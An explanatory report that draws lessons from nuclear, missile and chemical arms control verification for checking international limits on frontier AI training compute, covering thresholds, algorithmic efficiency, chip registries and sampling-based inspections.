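# What arms control verification teaches about checking limits on frontier AI training

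## What verification does, and what a training run is

Arms control verification checks whether states keep their agreements about weapons. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. Governments have used it on nuclear material, missiles, nuclear tests and chemical weapons for more than sixty years. Researchers now ask whether the same methods could check an agreement on AI, especially on the very large computations that produce frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems.

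Verification includes monitoring, comparison and judgment. A camera in a uranium store only does the monitoring. People must then compare the footage with the state's own account of what is in the store and decide what to make of any mismatch.

### What verification is for

The obvious purpose of verification is to catch violations, and timing matters as much as accuracy. A government that learns of a rival's forbidden weapon only once it is finished has few good options left. A panel of government experts, in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), asks for detection early enough that other states can bring the violator back into compliance or counter the threat, so that cheating brings no benefit.

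Verification can deter cheating as well as detect it, because a state that expects inspectors to catch it may never try. The standard agreement between states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, aims for both timely detection of nuclear material diverted to weapons and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", as quoted in IALANA's *Societal Verification*. Deterrence doesn't require perfect detection. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that a cheat can never be sure whether anyone will notice, or how soon, and that every extra source of information adds to the doubt. For example, a satellite picture and a shipping record may mean little separately and a good deal together. But verification can't deter a government that doesn't care who finds out, and the UN panel adds that deterrence needs clear and assured consequences.

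Verification also gives states that comply a regular, official way to show it, which helps because their rivals can't easily tell compliance from good concealment. States that cheat can exploit this by passing inspections at the sites they choose to show and then claiming to comply, though UNIDIR and VERTIC consider such cases relatively rare. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, carries detection, deterrence and confidence-building over to AI almost unchanged. Its one notable addition is that parties should be able to demonstrate compliance in an "open but secure manner".

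### From the limit to the response

Suppose two neighbours sign a troop agreement that UNIDIR and VERTIC mention. It starts at 35,000 soldiers and cuts that number by 10 per cent a year for five years.

They first have to define the limit. If each ten per cent cut is a tenth of the original force, 17,500 soldiers remain at the end; if it is a tenth of whatever is left, about 20,700 remain. They also have to decide whether border police count. Arms control treaties carry long lists of definitions to settle such questions. The choice of limit also determines how hard it will be to check compliance. A total ban is almost always easier to check than a ceiling, because a single forbidden item proves a violation. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles outright in 1987, rather than leave each side a few.

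Next, each neighbour declares how many soldiers it has and where, and updates the figures every year. Inspectors then check the declaration by visiting listed barracks, counting the soldiers, and comparing the count with the paperwork and with overhead images.

None of this finds a regiment that is on no list. Finding what a state has not declared requires other tools, such as satellites, intelligence tips and challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites. In the nuclear field, this search clearly takes longer than checking what states have declared. According to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, 138 states had in 2025 both a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA and an Additional Protocol, the supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access so that they can search for secret nuclear activity. For 75 of those states,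 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it vouched only for the declared material because it was still assessing whether anything undeclared existed, which is not an accusation that those states were hiding something.

Somebody then has to judge the evidence. If inspectors count 400 soldiers too many, they may have found a hidden battalion, a clerk's mistake, or a unit passing through on exercise. Many treaties therefore provide for questions and clarification before anyone makes an accusation. An international agency may do much of the assessing, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs panel says the final judgement on compliance rests with the states.

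The last step is the response. A state that has misread its duties may need only advice and help, while deliberate cheating calls for more, from formal demands for an explanation up to action by the UN Security Council. Inspectors don't impose penalties themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA has no authority to act directly against a violator, but that its governing board can refer a case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

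### Four families of treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits all but five of its parties to do without nuclear weapons. The exceptions are states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2017). These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Parties other than these five may run reactors and use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, but they must declare it and let IAEA inspectors check. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium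 opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Washington and Moscow checked their missile treaties themselves, without an international agency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) distinguishes two groups of agreements. In the first, each side relied on satellites and presumably spies. The second, stronger group includes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START, which took effect in 2011. Under these, the two sides declared the number, type and location of their treaty-limited weapons, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. START I also required each party to open the roofs of its missile silos at the other's request, so that satellites could count what was inside. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in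 February 2023.

Test bans rely mostly on remote sensors, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, sends out sound waves and can release radioactive particles into the air. The first ban, signed in 1963, left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) explains that seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on them needed on-site inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests as well but has never entered into force. Its monitoring network of about 300 sensor stations is already operating, but the on-site inspections it would authorise cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

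The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, bans an entire class of weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversees the destruction and also visits commercial plants, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection.

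The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspection or verification. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a party to the convention, and that the world learned of it from defectors.

### What happens in a training run

A frontier AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. During training, computers run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. A frontier run repeats this cycle with new batches for weeks or months. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance on problems whose answers a program can check,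 and this is also a training run.

Training a frontier model on a single chip would take centuries, so developers divide the work among thousands of specialised AI chips. Each chip needs results from the others to continue, so the chips constantly exchange data over a very fast network. A group of chips connected in this way is called a cluster. It draws a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so the building needs cooling on the same scale as its power supply. Daley reasonably calls a training cluster "a physical industrial installation", though many people picture it as software.

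Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, and engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The sum is easy to do. Take, as round numbers for illustration, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice, and run them for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

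Ten times as many chips could do the same work in six days, if the network connecting them were fast enough. An inspector who knows both the number and type of chips and the length of the run can therefore put an upper bound on the compute without reading the developer's code. Either one alone gives no such bound. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, which compounds to about a millionfold increase.

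A training run produces a file containing the weights. Anyone who holds the file can copy it and send it abroad over an ordinary network connection, which nobody can do with plutonium. Nearly everything an outsider could observe about the run, such as the chips, power and cooling, is present before and during the computation, and the file carries very little trace of it. Daley concludes that if monitors detect a prohibited run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, they provide information too late for it to serve as a warning.

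After a training run, the cluster moves on to other work. Its chips can serve paying customers, run permitted research or analyse intelligence for the government, and these uses may look much alike from outside the site.

### The reference agreement

A hypothetical agreement makes it easier to ask what each verification tool would have to do. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, published one in August 2026. Slightly simplified, it requires two states to declare, and allow monitoring of, every training run above a set amount of compute. This report calls it the reference agreement.

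In Daley's version, the parties are the United States and China, and the agreement would count compute on covered chips, the types of AI chip that the parties must declare. A state would have to declare any large run in advance and open it to monitoring. Failing to do either would be a violation, whatever the run's purpose. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of big clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If something looked wrong, it could request managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host protect its secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Deciding where to set the compute threshold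 is a separate and difficult problem.

The reference agreement is less restrictive than most arms control. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes between treaties that keep states away from an underlying technology (such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty), treaties that ban a weapon but leave the technology available, and treaties that limit numbers (such as New START). The reference agreement fits none of these categories neatly. Either state could train a model of any size if it declared the training and let the other state check, so each would gain warning of what the other was doing.

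Daley acknowledges assuming that both governments prefer mutual warning to the chance of surprising each other. A government that expects a lead in AI to make it permanently dominant has little reason to sign an agreement, and no monitoring technology will change that. He also acknowledges that considering only two parties is a simplification, because a working system would need the cooperation of other countries that host the chips and cloud services.

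No such agreement exists, and the talks between Washington and Beijing on AI have not produced one.

### Why people compare the two fields, and why others object

The comparison with arms control starts with physical inputs. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, and large clusters are hard to hide, unlike data or algorithms. Baker adds that inspectors in both fields would have to track dual-use items across a whole country, hold companies as well as governments to the rules, protect sensitive information, and contend with well-funded, skilled opponents.

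The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, regards applying arms control to AI as a category error. Arms control counts and caps weapons, but the institute sees AI as a general-purpose capability. It describes the rivalry over AI as a contest between industrial bases for chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never meant to handle.

Even writers who compare AI verification to arms control see limits in the comparison. Baker, writing in 2023, expected states to accept less cost and inconvenience for AI than they had for nuclear weapons because AI security ranked fairly low among their priorities, though he thought this might change. Daley adopts the methods of arms control but not much of its strategic logic. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's weapons, and a race that one side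 hopes to win permanently may lack that basis for agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's survey of expert opinion also found disagreement about whether verification between rival states can be built into computing hardware. The optimistic estimate was that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the pessimistic one was that it can't be done.

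## What to limit: nuclear material, chemicals, chips and compute

Inspectors can't measure danger directly, so arms control agreements limit something countable that stands in for it. The missile treaties counted missiles and launchers, nuclear safeguards count kilograms of uranium and plutonium, and the Chemical Weapons Convention relies partly on lists of chemicals. A good stand-in is something the dangerous activity requires and the other side can measure. Nuclear material meets both conditions unusually well. Training compute meets them fairly well at the moment, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling.

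### Why safeguards follow the material

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs a design, non-nuclear parts such as high explosives and triggers, and fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Most states could design a crude bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), a US think tank, which adds that some American college students have drawn plausible designs from unclassified information. Producing the fissile material is the hardest step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report to the US Congress. Controls have always concentrated on fissile material for this reason.

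Designs are also impossible to count, and sealing or destroying one copy of a file does not secure any others. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computer files from the Tinners, a family in the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) reports that the files included designs for warheads smaller and more sophisticated than the one whose blueprints Khan had sold to Libya. The Libyan blueprints went to Washington under IAEA seal. The Swiss government destroyed the Tinners' files, but a senior IAEA official doubted that the family had held the only copies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, a design reportedly also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities.

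When the IAEA estimates how fast a state could turn diverted uranium or plutonium into bomb components, it makes the worst-case assumption that the state has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts.

Even for a physical substance, the rules must define what is covered and when. Full accounting procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, rather than at the mine, and they can end when the material is used up or diluted beyond recovery. States can request exemptions for gram quantities in sensors, and can withdraw material for a permitted military use such as submarine reactors. In 1999 the agency's board settled for voluntary reporting of neptunium and americium, because it judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil at the time. The list of covered materials can stay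 short because very few elements can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

### How much missing material matters

Inspectors also need to know how large a loss should worry them. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. That amount is contained in 125 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment, but in only about 28 kg at 90 per cent. For uranium below 20 per cent, which needs further enrichment before it is usable in a bomb, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

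In 1977, an IAEA advisory group proposed numerical goals for inspections as provisional guidelines, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). Cochran considers the values for weapon-usable material technically indefensible and cites an earlier proposal to cut them about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is 4 kg. The IAEA's values include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, but the Office of Technology Assessment notes that a bomb-maker could recover much of that material.

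The critics are probably right about the physics, and the case for leaving the numbers alone is mostly about money. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, from an agency that is chronically short of funds. The Office of Technology Assessment also doubted that this would be the best use of extra money, since most of the new inspections would be at declared sites in states with the largest nuclear programs. Because inspection effort depended on the amount of material, it was already going to Japan, Germany and Canada instead of to the states that caused more concern. An AI agreement based on compute could have the same problem, with inspectors spending most of their time at the biggest and best-documented data centers.

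### A list and a catch-all

Chemists can make new poisons, so a treaty that banned only named chemicals would soon be incomplete. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this in two ways.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no uses outside warfare, and the other two cover chemicals with more civilian uses. The schedules determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the OPCW says explicitly that they don't define chemical weapons.

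The definition comes from the general purpose criterion, which bans any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount that fits that purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, summarises the rule as meaning that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as one. The ban also covers precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use so much of it, but a cylinder of chlorine that someone means to drop on a town is a chemical weapon.

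The Novichok nerve agents tested both devices. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, years before the convention took effect, yet they weren't on the schedules when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding them. Russia objected but relented after making its own proposal, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. On 27 November 2019 the member states approved both proposals, which added Novichoks and a group of carbamate nerve agents to Schedule 1. According to Chemistry World, the change covered five new chemical families and was the first addition in the treaty's history. Because whole families are listed, the treaty doesn't have to name every variant.

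The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok, which the Arms Control Association reports was not on the updated schedules. The general purpose criterion didn't need amending in either case, since a nerve agent meant for an assassination is a chemical weapon whatever its formula. But instruments can't detect intention, so the criterion mostly helps when there is already some evidence of what a chemical is for, while inspectors can work from the schedules every day.

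### Four things an AI agreement could limit

An AI agreement could limit model weights, capabilities, chips or training compute. Whichever it limits, verifying that a state complies doesn't show that the limit does any good. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors might be certain that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, or scored below a set mark on a test, and still not know whether it is safe.

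Weights are easy to copy, like the bomb designs on the Tinners' computers, but in one respect they are harder to control. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, while someone who obtains a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on up to 16,000 chips, but a compressed version runs on a single server with eight. Meta published the weights for anyone to download, and no later agreement can recall them.

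Measured capabilities are closest to what governments worry about. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber ability reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. However, a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it, and a developer who wants a low score has ways to get one.

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are used for. Training compute is more specific because it describes one run, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts.

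The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Llama 3.1 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

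6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Doing this in 60 days would take about 18,000 of the chips from the earlier example. An inspector can therefore compare the developer's account of the model with what the hardware could have done in that time.

For models that use only part of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who entered the full 671 billion would get a figure 18 times too high.

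Compute thresholds are already in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10^26. Llama 3.1 falls between the two. A 2023 US executive order also set reporting thresholds, at 10^26 for training and at 10^20 operations a second for computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All of these rules allow training above the threshold and use it to determine who must report or take precautions, as the reference agreement would.

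### The same capability for less compute

Specialists have argued for decades about whether a plutonium bomb takes 8 kg, 4 kg or less, but the underlying physics is fixed. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls as developers find better model designs, training methods and data.

Suppose a worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the same capability will take a ninth as much compute after two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If they become six times more efficient each year, it will take a thirty-sixth as much, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how many chips, running at the same speed as before, it would take to perform each of these amounts of compute in 60 days.

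| | 3 times a year | Chips for 60 days | 6 times a year | Chips for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 48,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 48,000 |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| After 4 years | 1.2 × 10^24 | 600 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 37 |

A cluster of 48,000 chips is a large industrial site, while 37 chips would fit in a room. With newer chips, the numbers would be even smaller.

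Estimates of the real rate vary a good deal. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. That interval alone means that a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP could need anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used scores on a wide range of tests, found higher rates that were still broadly consistent with earlier work.

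There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments and published results explained less than a hundredfold of it. Much of the rest came from improvements that help more as training gets larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this pattern holds, somebody with a small hidden cluster gains less from algorithmic progress than the headline figures imply. The last row of the table would then be too pessimistic, though it is unclear by how much.

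### What the size of one run leaves out

The 6 × N × D estimate fits a model that learns by reading text once, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever worked. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best tenth. Writing the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while training on the selected trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^23. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the weights would leave out more than three quarters of the total. The chips that write the attempts also don't need to be as tightly networked as those that update the weights, so they could be in another building, running a workload that looks like serving customers.

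Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute at inference, when it answers questions. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. Training compute was the same in both tests. A state that stayed below a training threshold could make up some of the lost performance this way, but it would need the extra compute for every question.

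In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using the same 32-billion-parameter starting model. The model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on worked answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The compute used in the smaller model's training run does not include the compute that went into R1. The larger model need not belong to the same developer, since paying for access to a rival's model may be enough to collect its answers.

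A state that copies a model's weights, by theft or download, gains its capability without doing any training. If it then trains Llama 3.1 with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it stays under a 10^25 limit on new runs, although the resulting model took more than 4 × 10^25 in total to train. The EU and California reduce this problem by adding later training to the original total. The EU's act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. A treaty could easily copy these definitions, but checking them would be harder, because inspectors would have to know where the starting weights and training data came from, and they can't learn that from the cluster itself.

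### Keeping the limit useful

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that it still covers high-risk development when that takes less compute, as Baker suggests. If amending an AI threshold took 27 months, as amending the chemical schedules did, and algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost twelvefold in the meantime. It would be better to write the reductions into the agreement at the start, or to let a technical body make them without a new round of diplomacy.

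Whether the threshold should fall depends on what the parties fear. If they fear a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. If each mainly fears that the other will pull ahead, the threshold could rise with the largest runs, which grow about fourfold a year according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's figures. A falling threshold also covers more and more universities and ordinary companies, and eventually runs too small for anyone to find.

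Another option is to limit each state's total stock of covered chips. Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation all need chips, so a cap would restrain all three without anyone having to decide what counts as a training run. Counting computing capacity would make more sense than counting chips, much as the IAEA counts the uranium-235 in a shipment rather than the tonnes of uranium. But a cap limits only how fast a state can compute, and 10,000 of the chips in our example would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The capped stock would also become more useful every year as algorithms improved. And a cap would restrict hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories, which is a much bigger sacrifice than the reference agreement requires. Baker's calculations about inspection costs also depend on there being no way around the rules using ordinary commercial chips.

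Capability tests could serve as a second trigger, much as the general purpose criterion backs up the chemical schedules. Developers would have to declare every training run above the compute threshold, and a smaller model would come under the agreement if it passed a set mark on, say, a test of offensive hacking. The EU's act already gives the Commission a similar power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, including its benchmark results. Capability tests seem the most promising way to catch distilled models and those that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. They can't replace the compute threshold, because inspectors can only test models they know about, and a model's weights already exist by the time it passes the mark.

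## Declarations, inventories and spot checks at known sites

Once the parties have agreed on what to limit, inspectors can check declarations, as the IAEA has done with uranium and plutonium for decades. Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, much of which passes through factories as liquid or powder. But companies had bought millions of AI chips before any government considered counting them.

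### Accounting for plutonium

A nuclear operator keeps accounts much as a shop keeps track of its stock. It starts with the amount it measured at the last stocktaking, adds everything that has arrived since, and subtracts everything that has left. This gives the amount that ought to be there. The operator then measures what is there, and inspectors verify the result. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

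MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X the total of all increases, Y the total of all decreases, and PE the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator can find only 590 kg, the MUF is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

Whether 10 kg is alarming depends on the facility. A store of intact fuel assemblies should have a MUF of zero, because inspectors can count the assemblies. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, has to calculate the amount from volumes, weights and laboratory samples, so some MUF is normal.

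At a large plant, even a normal accounting error can involve a lot of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, uses the example of Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA expects a 1 per cent uncertainty when a reprocessing plant closes its accounts. At Rokkasho this is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

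A loss would have to be larger still before inspectors could rely on noticing it. If they want false alarms no more than 5 per cent of the time, they can't raise the alarm until the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For a 95 per cent chance of crossing that line, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above it. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

E = 3.29 × σ × A

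where σ is the relative measurement error and A the amount of plutonium that passes through between stocktakings. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of MIT put E at 246 kg for Rokkasho with one stocktaking a year, or more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly stocktakings would bring it down to about 20 kg, which is still too much. Smaller plants do better. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published an analysis of a model fuel factory which found that inspectors could meet their goals for detecting a sudden theft at up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year.

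Some large shortfalls have had mundane causes. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, mostly because plutonium powder stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment before the figure fell below 10 kg. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounts showed signs of the loss before its safety instruments did, but only eight months after the leak began.

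An operator stealing plutonium can try to hide the loss inside the measurement error or exaggerate how much plutonium went into the waste. It can also leave the stolen plutonium on the books, so that the material unaccounted for (MUF) stays near zero but some containers hold less than the records state. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring containers themselves. Baker found no public record of a state diverting a significant quantity from a site under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq planned to do so, but bombing in the 1991 Gulf War destroyed other equipment it needed. The lack of recorded cases may mean that the accounts deter theft, or that governments wanting a bomb prefer to build a secret plant.

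### Seals, cameras and random samples

Remeasuring everything at every visit would take too long, so the IAEA seals containers and points cameras at storage areas. A seal shows whether somebody has opened the container but doesn't keep anyone out, and its unique features make it hard to replace with a copy. If the seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors can rely on their previous measurement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends the same standard for AI hardware, which should reveal tampering but needn't make it impossible.

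Seals would suit chips in a warehouse better than chips in use. Faulty chips interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3.1 well over 100 times in 54 days, so technicians need to be able to open the racks. Inspectors would probably have to leave the racks unsealed and check some of the chips at each visit.

The IAEA already checks random samples of nuclear items. Its formula for the size of the sample is

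n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

where N is the number of items, r the number that somebody has removed or altered, and β the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are prepared to accept.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors will accept a 10 per cent chance of missing this, then n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)), or about 230. The reason is simple. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be, and 0.99 multiplied by itself 230 times is about 0.1. The sample has to grow quickly when fewer chips are missing:

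| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chips to check for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 20,600 |

The sample size inspectors need depends much more on the proportion of chips missing than on the size of the stock. If a million chips were declared and 10,000 were missing, checking a random sample of 230 from the declaration would give inspectors about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

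These numbers hold only if the operator can't predict which items will be checked and inspectors can recognise a bad one. Take a store of 1,000 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg could empty four cans. Inspectors would have to check about 440 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, but a crude measurement would be enough to identify it. The thief could instead take 80 g from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only 23 cans for the same chance of finding one, but with an instrument that can detect a 4 per cent loss. The IAEA therefore makes rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few.

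A missing chip is like the empty can. A chip that somebody has altered, for example to produce false records of its work, is more like the can that is 80 grams short. Checking 230 chips doesn't help if the test can't detect the alteration.

### What the missile treaties added

Washington and Moscow updated their declarations under the INF Treaty, START I and New START as they destroyed missiles. The declarations gave a figure for each base, which made them easier to check. If Russia had declared only a national total, the United States would have needed to know about a large share of Russian bases to prove the total false. A single visit can be enough to disprove the figure for one base. Serial numbers on missiles made it harder to substitute one missile for another.

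The treaties allowed each side between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and inspectors mostly counted and used tape measures. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensively they were verified, and these three scored highest. The paper attributes this to the symmetry between the two sides, since each could demand as much from the other as it had to give. Treaties with many parties scored lower even when they covered equally dangerous weapons. This is mildly encouraging for the reference agreement, which also has two parties of comparable power.

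The two countries also stationed teams of 30 outside a few missile factories to check anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and achieved little. Baker suggests reviving it at chip factories, where it would be even harder. A missile stage needs a truck or a railway wagon, but one person can lift a carrier of 25 silicon wafers, which holds more than a thousand unfinished AI chips.

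### A registry of chips

Baker's 2023 design is meant to show that verification is possible, and he does not offer it as a policy proposal. Under it, states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation. They would also report the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, warehouses and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them.

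Counting would begin at the factory. Instruments on the production line would record output, and inspectors would compare it with the factory's purchases of materials. At a data center, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms to find any undeclared ones, and watch the exits so that staff couldn't remove chips during the inspection. A minimum holding period would stop an operator from claiming that it had just shipped whichever chips the inspectors asked for. Somebody could also report working chips as scrapped, much as a plutonium thief can overstate how much was lost as waste. Inspectors would therefore watch the destruction of old chips, or the rules would require operators to store them until they were obsolete.

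The MUF formula also works for chips: opening stock, plus chips made or received, minus chips shipped or destroyed, minus chips counted. The result should be zero, so a registry avoids the measurement error that makes Rokkasho difficult to verify.

The small number of manufacturers also helps. TSMC dominates the making and packaging of advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*. Inspectors could compare the memory makers' sales with the declared number of finished chips. Anyone who smuggled wafers out of a factory would still have to find memory and a packaging plant. In the reference agreement, though, records from TSMC would not be enough, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces AI chips for Huawei. China would have to open SMIC's factories to similar checks.

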